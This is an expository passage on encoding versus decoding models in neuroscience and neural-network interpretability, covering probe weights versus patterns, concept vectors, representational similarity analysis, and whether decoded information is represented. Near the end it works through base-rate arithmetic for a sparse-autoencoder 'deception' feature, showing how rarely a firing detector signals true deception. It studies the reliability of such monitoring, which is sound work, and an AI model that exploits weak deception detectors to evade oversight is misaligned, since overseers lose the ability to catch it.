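A decoder tests whether activity predicts a feature, regardless of what else makes the activity vary. An encoding model measures how much of the variation in activity the features explain. A feature can be easy to decode and still explain little of that variation. For example, suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1. One unit is always 1 for sentences about sport and −1 for sentences about cooking, and the other 99 are unrelated to the topic. A decoder can identify the topic perfectly from the first unit. An encoding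 model that predicts the layer's activity from the topic explains all of that unit's variance but none of the other units', so it explains 1% of the total.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) argue in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that the choice between encoding and decoding is a technical matter if the aim is only to show that a region contains some information. Decoders are often more sensitive because they combine many voxels and allow for noise that the voxels share. They are also fairly safe because researchers test them on new data, where a wrong statistical assumption lowers accuracy instead of producing a false discovery.

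The direction matters more for a theory of what the brain computes. In perception, the stimulus causes the brain activity, so an encoding model that starts from raw images runs in the same direction as the brain's processing. A decoder that predicts the stimulus from the activity runs in the opposite direction, so it can reveal the products of that processing but not the process. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make an exception for decoders that predict behaviour, such as errors and reaction times, because brain activity causes behaviour, but they add that such decoders are rare.

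Encoding models have a problem of their own, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the feature fallacy. Suppose a voxel's response is 3A + L, where A indicates whether the picture shows an animal and L whether it shows something large. The same response equals 2(A + L) + (A − L), so a model built on the features A + L and A − L predicts it equally well. The success of a model built on A and L is therefore no evidence that the brain uses those two features in particular. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which rules out some alternatives but leaves infinitely many. For example, if the two new features are divided by √2, their weights become 2√2 and √2. The squares of these weights add up to 10, as do the squares of 3 and 1, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both models.

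A good prediction also doesn't show that the model is right. Even a poor model can explain a significant amount of variance if it has enough adjustable weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore recommend comparing several models and measuring how much of the explainable variance, the part that isn't noise, each accounts for. A network's activations don't have this noise, so a complete model should explain all of their variance.

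### Which model for which goal

Ivanova and colleagues match each of five research goals to a design:

| Goal | Direction | How flexible the model may be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the activity predicts a feature at all | Decoder | No limit | Predicting a clinical disorder from brain data |
| Find out which of two feature sets fits the system better | Encoding model | No fixed limit, but the feature sets should be comparable in complexity | Comparing the sounds of words with their grammar |
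| Choose what to change in an intervention | Either | No limit | Finding units that respond to part of speech, then silencing them |
| Find out whether later stages could easily use a feature | Decoder | Limited to what a later stage could compute | Using a weighted sum to imitate a downstream neuron |
| Find out how the system arranges its information | Either | As simple as possible, because the form of the model is the hypothesis | Testing whether categories become linearly separable in deeper layers |

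The second goal is the clearest case for an encoding model. A decoder may be able to read both the sounds and the grammar of a sentence from the same brain region. If the sounds account for much more of the region's activity, the region is probably closer to a sound processor. Ivanova and colleagues take this argument from a 2011 paper by Naselaris and colleagues. The comparison has to be fair, though, because a feature set that listed every letter of every word would almost certainly predict activity better than a set of grammatical labels, while explaining very little.

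Most probing studies use decoders whatever their goal. That is reasonable for the first and fourth goals, but the two require different decoders.

### Decoding from the retina

A strong enough decoder can extract from an early stage of processing any information that another decoder extracts from a later stage. Suppose the later activity is a function g of the earlier activity X₁, and a decoder D identifies objects from the later activity. Then the combined decoder D(g(X₁)) identifies them from the earlier activity with the same accuracy. This is a practical form of the data processing inequality.

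The retina is the first stage of vision, so an unlimited decoder could identify any object from retinal activity that it could identify from activity in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". The decoder's success would not show that the retina recognises objects, because the decoder would be doing the recognising.

An image with two pixels, a and b, each 0 or 1, shows how a linear decoder can reveal a difference between two stages of processing. Suppose the decoder must tell whether the pixels match, as they do in (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not in (0, 1) and (1, 0). No linear decoder can do this from the pixels. Its scores for the two matching images always add up to the same total as its scores for the other two, so it can't give both matching images positive scores and both of the others negative scores. If the next stage computes |a − b|, a linear decoder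 can do the task by checking whether that number is above one half. This stage has lost information, since it no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), but it has made it easy to read whether the pixels match. A flexible decoder could compute |a − b| from the pixels itself, so its success would hide the difference between the stages.

The argument assumes that each stage receives all its input from the one before, but the brain's visual areas don't form such a simple chain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that about a third of the possible pairs of areas in the primate visual system are connected, and signals can skip stages or travel back. In a transformer, the argument holds for a whole layer but not for one token's vector, because the network moves information between tokens. The last token's vector at layer 15 may contain facts about the start of the sentence that were absent from the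 same token's vector at layer 1.

### The case for linear decoders

Linear decoders are popular because a neuron can compute roughly the same thing, a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear decoder can read a feature, a downstream neuron connected to enough of the same cells could read it too. Neuroscientists sometimes call such information explicit.

Besides restricting the decoder, researchers have to choose the test images carefully. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a linear decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. It should work even on retinal activity, because any two different photographs produce different patterns in the retina. Training on more photographs doesn't help if the decoder is tested on the same ones, because a decoder with many weights can learn each photograph separately. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the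 decoder on cats and dogs that weren't in the training photographs.

Even then, an accuracy of 70% is ambiguous in a brain. The region may separate cats and dogs perfectly, with the errors coming from noise in the scan, or its patterns for the two animals may themselves overlap. Scan noise can't explain the errors of a network probe.

Linear decoders can also underestimate how much information a system could use, because the system can perform nonlinear operations. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many computations in dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive input, are nonlinear, as are most steps from one network layer to the next. In a typical transformer, however, each layer starts by taking weighted sums of a rescaled copy of its input, so a linear probe approximates that first step fairly well.

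Some researchers avoid a strict division into linear and nonlinear decoders. Voita and Titov (2020), cited by Ivanova and colleagues, measure the length of the description needed to map activations to labels. This shows how easily a feature can be extracted, not only whether it can be. Others have weighed a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Flexible probes can also memorise labels, even random ones, and control tasks can expose this.

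### Why large weights can mislead

A linear decoder's weights can be badly misleading about which voxels its information comes from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a decoder can give a large weight to a voxel without any signal and a small weight to one that carries the signal. They imagine a surgeon who relies on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut, and who could therefore remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

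Their simplest example has two channels, which could be voxels or electrodes:

**x₁ = s + d**

**x₂ = d**

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat, that affects both channels. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel contains only d, but its weight is as large as the first channel's because subtracting it removes d from the first channel.

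To find where the signal is, the researcher has to turn the decoder round. Let ŝ = w·x be the decoder's output, with every variable measured from its average. She looks for a pattern a, with one number per channel, such that

**x = aŝ + ε**

and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over trials removes the last term. On the left, the average of xŝ equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, which lists how strongly each varies and how strongly they vary together. On the right, the average of aŝ² is a times the variance of ŝ. Therefore

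**a = Σw / Var(ŝ)**

Suppose that s has a variance of 1, d has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. The first channel then has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives

**Σw = (5×1 + 4×(−1), 4×1 + 4×(−1)) = (1, 0)**

The variance of ŝ is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), and it correctly places the signal in the first channel alone.

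Each entry of Σw is the covariance between a channel and the decoder's output, which makes the pattern a simple encoding model. Researchers can get much the same pattern without a decoder by calculating each channel's covariance with the label. This is the traditional one-voxel-at-a-time analysis that MVPA was meant to improve on. The decoder is still better at detecting the signal. In the example, the first channel alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with s, while the decoder recovers s perfectly.

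A channel without signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages for two conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

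They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor was in the upper left and upper right. The weights of three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, correlated with the true signal map at only 0.44 to 0.76. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All three versions had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these were so consistent across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant.

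A penalty that sets most weights to zero may not leave only the channels that matter, though researchers sometimes hope it will. In the two-channel example, a decoder that uses only the first channel has weights (1, 0), but its output is s + d and its pattern is (1, 0.8). Its sparse weights extract a quantity that is spread over both channels. This pattern would also mislead someone looking for s, because the decoder hasn't separated s from d. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise reading a pattern only together with the decoder's accuracy.

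If two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern for one also highlights the channels of the other, and no analysis of the same data can separate them. The signs of a pattern's entries can also be hard to interpret, because class labels, penalties and correlations between sources can affect them. For this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the size of each entry when it applies the conversion to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields.

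Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest locating information more simply, by ignoring the weights and comparing accuracies. The researcher moves a small window, or searchlight, through the brain and trains a separate decoder at each position. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they train a probe at every layer. Neither approach shows which units within the window or layer carry the signal.

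### Concept vectors in artificial networks

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that represents a concept. Researchers often find one by training a linear probe and using its weights, which gives a concept activation vector. Haufe's argument applies directly, with units in place of voxels and other concepts in place of the heartbeat, so a large weight on a unit may mean only that the unit helps to cancel something unrelated.

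The alternative is to subtract the mean activation for examples without the concept from the mean activation for examples with it. This difference in means is the network version of Haufe's pattern. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) start from the covariance between the activations and the concept label and show that it reduces to the difference in means when there are two labels.

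The choice matters in practice if someone uses the vector to change the network. In the two-channel example, let s be how much a sentence is about sport and d its length. Adding the weight vector (1, −1) to the activations raises s by 2 but also lowers d by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged.

Pahde and colleagues tested this in image networks where they could work out the true direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin-lesion photographs, so that a network learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then compared activations for the same photograph with and without a timestamp to find the direction in which the timestamp moved them. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, although those weights better separated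 photographs with a timestamp from those without.

They then retrained the networks with a penalty for being sensitive to the concept vector, in order to remove the shortcut. They estimated how much of the network's decision depended on the timestamp area of the image:

| Concept vector used for the correction | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before correction) | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
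| Logistic regression weights | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Support vector machine weights | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Pattern | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The pattern's advantage was large in VGG16 and slight in the other two networks. In ResNet-18, correction with the pattern raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73 on test images that all had a timestamp, while correction with the best classifier weights raised it only to 0.60. But the pattern also cut accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, while the other methods hardly changed it. The experiment is better evidence for the theory about directions than for the pattern as a general repair tool.

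The wrong vector can also distort tests of whether a network responds to a concept. One such test, TCAV, measures the fraction of cases in which a small step along the concept vector would raise the network's score for a class. A result near 0.5 means the concept has little influence. Pahde and colleagues designed a two-dimensional model to be insensitive to a concept. Using the pattern as the concept vector gave the correct result however they rotated the distractor, but the result from using classifier weights changed with the rotation.

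Work on language models has found a similar difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" states. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, so any two training sets shared three quarters of their data. They compared the resulting vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the least similar pair of the five, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 (about 35 degrees) in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 (about 33 degrees) in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 0.99 (about 8 degrees) for both the patterns and the differences in means.

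That is a good reason to distrust an interpretation based on one probe's weights. Stability is weaker evidence that the difference in means is the right direction, since the misleading weights in Haufe's simulation were also stable. For example, if every sport sentence in the data is short, the difference in means will reliably reflect length as well as sport.

The probe's weights are usually the better choice for reading a concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can find a direction that separates two groups better than the line between their averages does. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

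The difference in means is the usual direction for changing a model's behaviour, but it isn't always the best one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions ranging from a probe direction that corrects for covariance to the plain difference in means. In the two-channel example, the range would run from (1, −1) to (1, 0). Across three families of language models, the best direction for changing behaviour depended on the concept, the layer, the method and the texts, and an intermediate direction sometimes did better than the difference in means. When the researchers transferred directions between models, probes kept most of their accuracy, while the difference in means lost more of its effect on behaviour in most pairs of models.

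### Comparing patterns by their distances

Decoders and encoding models both need a set of features or labels. Representational similarity analysis instead describes a brain region or network layer by how much its activity patterns differ between stimuli. The researcher measures the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli and records the distances in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.

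Consider photographs of a cat, a dog and a car. In a brain region with two voxels, the patterns are (0, 0) for the cat, (5, 0) for the dog and (5, 12) for the car. In a network layer with three units, they are (0, 0, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12). In an earlier layer with two units, they are (0, 12), (0, 0) and (5, 0). The ordinary straight-line distances are:

| Pair | Brain region | Network layer | Earlier layer |
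|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Dog and car | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The brain region and the first network layer have identical distances, even though one has two channels and the other has three. Both place the two animals close together and the car far away. The earlier layer instead places the dog near the car, perhaps because both photographs have grass in the background.

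A linear classifier wouldn't reveal this. In all three systems it can separate any one of the photographs from the other two, so without noise its accuracy is always 100%. The distances still show which photographs each system represents as similar.

Researchers usually compare two systems by correlating their lists of distances. The brain region's list has a correlation of 1 with the first layer's and about −0.29 with the earlier one's. Three distances are far too few for a real study, but 100 stimuli give 4,950, one for each pair.

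The method is particularly useful for comparing brains with networks because it doesn't require matching voxels with units. It also avoids fitting a separate linear model to each voxel, so it needs less training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two corrections for noise in brain data. The first accounts for noise that voxels share. Noise also makes patterns look further apart than they are, even when the true patterns are the same, so the second correction multiplies the differences found in independent sets of measurements to average out the noise.

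Distances can miss information that a decoder finds. In the layer of 100 units, a probe decodes the topic perfectly, but the topic contributes only 1% of the variance and barely affects the distances between sentences. Matching distances also don't show which features the two systems use, because rotating all the patterns leaves every distance unchanged. A researcher could find that a brain region and a network layer arrange photographs in the same way and still not know whether either has a unit, or even a direction, for animals.

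## Whether decoded information is represented and used

Ritchie and colleagues reject the decoder's dictum, the claim that decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

On the modest definition that Ritchie and colleagues adopt, a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays its part in the system because of that information. A tree's rings carry information about its age but do not represent it in this sense, because nothing in the tree depends on that information. A pattern in V1 represents a grating's tilt only if it varies with the tilt and later processing uses that variation.

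### The argument for the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues cite examples of this reasoning published between 2005 and 2014, in answer to scientists who might object that nobody in the field reasons this way. Kamitani and Tong suggested that their method could help to study the neural basis of many kinds of mental content. In a 2013 review, Kriegeskorte and Kievit went further and defined a property as explicitly represented if it can be read out with a linear combination of neurons' activities. Not all studies reason this way. Harrison and Tong, for example, decoded a remembered grating from V1 and concluded that memory uses the area, which is a claim about where processing happens, not about what a pattern represents.

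Researchers who rely on the dictum seldom spell out why it should be true, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument from four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from activity patterns, those patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it, or the pattern would not be a code.
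3. A representation is information in a format that the rest of the brain can use.
4. Linear classifiers resemble the way the brain reads its own signals.

The first two premises are not enough to establish the dictum. They imply that everything represented is decodable, but the dictum is the converse, that what is decodable is probably represented. The retina, for example, contains all the visual information the brain will ever get about an object, but not in a usable format. The fourth premise is meant to rule out such cases. If a linear classifier can stand in for a downstream neuron, any information it decodes must already be in a usable format.

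### Greedy decoders

Ritchie and colleagues dispute the last step, arguing that linear decoders, like nonlinear ones, are "informationally greedy". Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear decoders because they can extract information that the brain could not. Training a linear decoder finds whatever weighted sum best separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes that sum.

A linear decoder can combine many weak differences into a much more accurate prediction than any one of them allows. Suppose 100 voxels each respond slightly more in one condition than in the other, by a fifth of the standard deviation of their noise, and the noise is independent. A decoder using one voxel identifies the condition correctly 54% of the time. Adding up all 100 voxels with equal weights multiplies the difference by 100 but the noise only by 10, so accuracy rises to 84%. The calculation is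 the same whether the small differences come from the neural code, the arrangement of blood vessels or the edge of the picture. The best-studied case is the tilt of a grating, which could be decodable because of at least three different causes.

Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy can give the wrong answer about which one specialises in a feature. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) showed people red or green dots that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, and found information about the direction of motion across visual cortex. According to Ritchie and colleagues, classification was 86% accurate in V1 but only 65% accurate in V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Seymour and colleagues did not conclude that V1 was the more specialised of the two, because the areas may be organised differently.

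Seymour and colleagues were less cautious about another result. Two of their displays contained both colours and both directions, and differed only in whether the red dots or the green ones turned clockwise. Classifiers could tell these displays apart from activity in V1, which they took to indicate "an explicit coding of conjunctions" there. This inference relies on the dictum. If linear decoders are greedy, the result shows that V1 patterns differ between the two displays, but the brain need not use that difference to bind colour to motion.

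The motion result counts directly against even the weaker claim that the region with the best decoding is the one that represents the property. In the macaque face patches, neurons carried information about identity that fMRI decoders missed. This is a counterexample to the idea, also suggested by the weaker claim, that poor decoding is evidence that information is absent.

V1 may still represent motion, since some of its cells respond to it. A few misleading cases also don't establish how often decodable information goes unused, and without knowing that, we can't say how weak the evidence from decoding is. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim about representation alongside other evidence, but they object to treating it as strong evidence by itself.

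### Decoding and behaviour

A more promising defence links decoding to behaviour. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (De Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes information available to the experimenter from information available to the cortex. One way to look for the second kind is to test whether a decoder tends to be correct on the same trials as the participant.

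Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) tested whether decodable information affects behavior, using a task in which people had to tell shapes apart. According to Ritchie and colleagues, shape category could be decoded from both the early visual areas, which contain maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex. In the lateral occipital cortex, the decoder worked on trials that participants got right and failed on trials they got wrong. The early areas showed no such difference, so apparently only the lateral occipital pattern affected the answers.

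Lapses in viewing cannot easily explain this result. If participants had looked away on the trials they got wrong, decoding from the early areas should have been worse on those trials too. But the result is still a correlation. Attention, for instance, might improve both the lateral occipital pattern and the answer without one causing the other.

Ritchie and colleagues consider such links valuable but insufficient. V1 activity can predict whether a person is experiencing a visual illusion, yet they see no reason to conclude that V1 represents anything beyond simple features such as orientation and brightness. V1 affects behaviour through the areas it feeds. If V1 registers the edges of an object and a later area works out the shape from them, clear edge signals will usually lead to clear shape signals. A shape decoder trained on V1 would then do better on trials that the participant got right,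 even though the brain uses only edge information from V1 and gets the shape from the later area.

One proposed test of whether the brain represents and uses decoded information examines the format of that information. Psychologists have long modelled judgements with a "psychological space", in which similar things lie close together, and they use the distances to predict choices and reaction times. If the patterns in a brain region form such a space, the distances between them should predict the same behaviour. Sha and colleagues, for example, collected similarity ratings for pictures of animals and objects and compared them with distances between fMRI patterns. Where the two matched, the patterns varied mostly along one dimension, which seemed to run gradually from less to more animate rather than dividing animate from inanimate.

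Carlson and Ritchie tested a more specific prediction, that people respond faster when their brain activity patterns are further from a linear classifier's boundary. The prediction comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions in which a person compares an internal quantity with a boundary and decides faster when the quantity is far from it. Both fMRI and magnetic recordings showed the predicted relationship. This is better evidence than accuracy, because a decoder could separate two categories perfectly even if distance from its boundary had no relation to reaction times. However, a picture that is easy to see might produce both a distinctive pattern and a fast response. Ritchie and colleagues do not think the results are enough to establish what the region represents.

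### When several labels fit one pattern

The greedy-decoder objection concerns which information a decoder uses. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard (2021) raise the problem of what to call that information. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to tell living things from non-living ones and concludes that she has found the patterns that represent these categories. Her labels are then lost. A colleague finds the pictures, notices that the things in them differ in size, and trains a decoder to tell small from large. This decoder works equally well because every living thing in the set happened to be small.

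Gessell and colleagues agree with the obvious solution, which is to run another experiment with large animals and small tools, but point out that some further property might still coincide with the labels. They suggest that the problem also arises in real experiments. Haxby and colleagues decoded categories such as bottles and chairs from ventral temporal cortex. Later studies found that activity there also varies with whether an object is bigger than a person and whether it is animate. The pattern for a bottle might therefore represent bottles, things smaller than a person, or inanimate things.

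This argument is strongest against the claim that a pattern has one exact meaning. An experiment that varies size separately from whether something is alive can rule out a real alternative, and scientists rarely rule out every conceivable one. The argument is still a serious objection to most single decoding studies, because they vary only a few properties.

Errors make the ambiguity worse. Philosophers usually hold that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A fuel gauge can point to "full" when the tank is empty, but spots cannot mean measles in someone who doesn't have it. If the decoder labels a cow "non-living", the first neuroscientist might say that the brain misrepresented the cow as non-living, while her colleague could say that it correctly represented the cow as large. The mistake might also be the decoder's alone, since a participant can recognise a cow on a trial that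 the decoder gets wrong.

Gessell and colleagues also argue that decoders can mislead even when "represents" means only "varies with". A decoder with two labels has to divide all its confidence between them, even if neither fits. Suppose it separates dogs from cats by a score for friendliness minus aloofness, which it turns into a probability with the softmax function. It would give a friendly-looking teddy bear with a score of 3 a 95% probability of being a dog. A rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof would score 0 and get 50% for each label, although a rabbit is far more like a dog or a cat than a teddy bear is.

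A result of 50% can mean that the new item resembles both categories or neither. In a memory experiment, the participant may have recalled both of two associated items or forgotten both. Adding a third, neutral category helps separate these cases, but the researcher then doesn't know which features the decoder uses to recognise the neutral examples.

Researchers have sometimes relied heavily on failures to decode as evidence for a theory. According to the activity-silent theory of working memory, the brain can hold something in memory without sustained activity, and part of the evidence is that decoders could not detect the remembered item. Gessell and colleagues argue that a null result is not enough to support the theory, though they do not claim that the theory is wrong. Decoding might have succeeded with a different classifier or different stimuli, such as moving images instead of still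 ones.

### The same premises in a neural network

The first two premises are at least as well supported for a network as for a brain. The network's activations are free of measurement noise, and later layers get information about the input only from earlier activations, so any information they use must be recoverable from those activations in some way.

Researchers can also partly test the premise that linear classifiers resemble the system's own readout, because they know the weights of the sums that a typical transformer layer computes first. Suppose one component of the next layer receives only the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₃. A probe might read the topic of a sentence from x₁ − x₂, but that component could not, because x₁ − x₂ can change while both of its inputs stay the same. Neuroscientists can rarely do this check because they lack such weights. In a large model, though, many components read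 from the residual stream, so few directions are likely to go entirely unread.

A unit can receive information without using it, because most of the computation from one layer to the next is nonlinear. For example, suppose the difference between two activations, x₁ − x₂, carries the topic, so a linear probe can decode the topic perfectly. A unit in the next layer computes x₁ − x₂ − 5 and sets negative results to zero. If the difference never exceeds 5, the unit always outputs zero, and the topic has no effect on later computation through that unit.

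Some of the evidence against the dictum also does not apply to artificial networks. The explanation for the motion result depends on voxels distorting a comparison, and comparing two network layers involves no voxels. The problem of cross-cutting labels still applies, and a network may still carry information that it does not use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can decode information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many examples from the full dataset. They then froze the networks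 and trained probes to tell past tense from present. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property had varied during training. The table gives their accuracy for a network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages the resulting vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property probed | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
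|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Much of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, because accuracy fell sharply when training started from random vectors instead. Even then, accuracy stayed above chance and was still nearly the same whether or not the property had varied.

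Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task for fuller control. They trained a network to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained one considerably better than chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information. A simple explanation consistent with this is that training does little to remove irrelevant information when a network has spare capacity.

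The study's probes had a hidden layer and were therefore nonlinear, so the results don't directly contradict a version of the dictum restricted to linear decoders. The study also covered only older network designs, and the researchers left transformers to later work. Language models are also trained on a different task, predicting the next word of ordinary text, which benefits from information about tense, number and almost any other property of a sentence. Information that plays no part in one answer may be in the model because it helps with others. In that case, the model does use the information a probe finds, but a researcher would be wrong to cite it as an explanation of that particular answer.

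### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these philosophical demands into tests for networks. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
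- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

A successful probe is enough for the first. Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label:

**I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)**

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before the activations h are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's expected prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is at least H(Z | h). Suppose half the sentences are about sport and half about cooking, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe has an expected error of 0.3 bits on new sentences, at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the topic.

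To meet the criterion of use, a researcher would have to intervene to reduce the information about the property, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and find that the system does its task less well. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information for every probe that could plausibly resemble their decoding. She suggests including only linear probes that are no larger than their accuracy requires, but allows that evidence about a particular model could change the list. On this account, a probe is a hypothesis about how the later layers decode the property, whereas under the dictum it is a substitute for that decoding.

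It is also hard to remove one piece of information from a model without changing anything else. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", where a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". To do this, the model may need to encode which nouns are singular and which noun is the subject. The same vector may carry both facts, so an attempt to remove the first can damage the second, and researchers could not tell from a wrong answer which loss caused it.

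Her example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suspect that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that outputs "verb" would fit this explanation, but the probe itself could be wrong. If the explanation is right, changing the activation so that later layers treat the word as a noun should make the model accept the sentence. Gessell and colleagues had no comparable test to decide between their two accounts of the cow, and they too conclude that evidence of representation in the brain will probably require interventions.

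Philosophers disagree about how much of this list is necessary. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why representing something can't just be carrying information about it in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense. On his account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which would make misrepresentation impossible. Harding's statistical measure avoids this problem because activations can reduce uncertainty about a property across thousands of sentences and still indicate the wrong value for one of them.

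*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's criterion of misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The 2025 paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for whether something is a representation should not require the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which is acceptable for analysing a particular application but undesirable in a general theory.

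*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria for when an internal state counts as a belief. It also treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes, while its accuracy and use criteria closely resemble Harding's other two. Use is harder to establish for beliefs than for grammar, because it is unclear what procedure connects a model's beliefs to its answers. All these proposals require evidence of use beyond a probe's success, a requirement the decoder's dictum is meant to avoid.

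### From a firing feature to a concept

Ritchie and colleagues compare the dictum to reverse inference, which the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined in an influential 2006 paper. A typical experiment shows that a brain area becomes active when people look at faces. In reverse inference, researchers observe activity in that area and conclude that the person was looking at a face. This conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the area responds selectively to faces. Gessell and colleagues note that the fusiform face area also responds to invented objects called greebles, and to cars and birds in people who are experts on them.

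The same inference occurs whenever someone sees that a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "deception" is active and concludes that the text or the model is deceptive. How far the evidence supports this depends on three numbers. The hit rate h is how often the feature fires when the concept is present, the false alarm rate f is how often it fires when the concept is absent, and the base rate b is how common the concept is. Bayes' theorem then gives:

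**P(concept | feature fires) = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))**

Suppose the hit rate is 90%, the false alarm rate is 5% and the concept occurs in 1% of passages. Among 10,000 passages, 100 contain the concept, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 495 of the 9,900 passages that don't contain the concept. So only 90 of the 585 passages on which it fires, or about 15%, contain the concept.

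A typical test would not reveal this, because researchers often evaluate probes and features on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. On such a set, this feature would be right 92.5% of the time, and the concept would be present in 95% of the cases where it fired. The feature's error rates are the same in both settings, but ordinary text has far more negative examples for each positive one, so a larger share of the feature's firings are false alarms.

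Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, since the concept would be present in only 100 of the 595 passages on which the feature fired, or 17%. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more. With the hit rate unchanged, it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for the concept to be 90% likely when the feature fires. If a second feature had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, the concept would be present in about 77% of the passages on which both fired. But the errors of features from one autoencoder may well occur on the same passages, which would make the gain smaller.

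Researchers can miss this problem because they usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, where false alarms may be much rarer. Suppose the feature's activation exceeds some high threshold in 40% of the passages that contain the concept and in 0.05% of the others. The concept would be present in 89% of the passages above the threshold, so the label would look well chosen, even though a weaker activation would be poor evidence for the concept.

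Network researchers can measure these rates more easily than neuroscientists can. They can run a model on millions of ordinary passages and check a random sample of those that activate the feature, whereas nobody has a comparable record of how often a given mental process occurs in daily life. Someone still has to decide, without relying on the feature, which passages contain the concept. This is straightforward for a mention of football but much harder for an intention to deceive.

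## Testing a decoded concept by intervention

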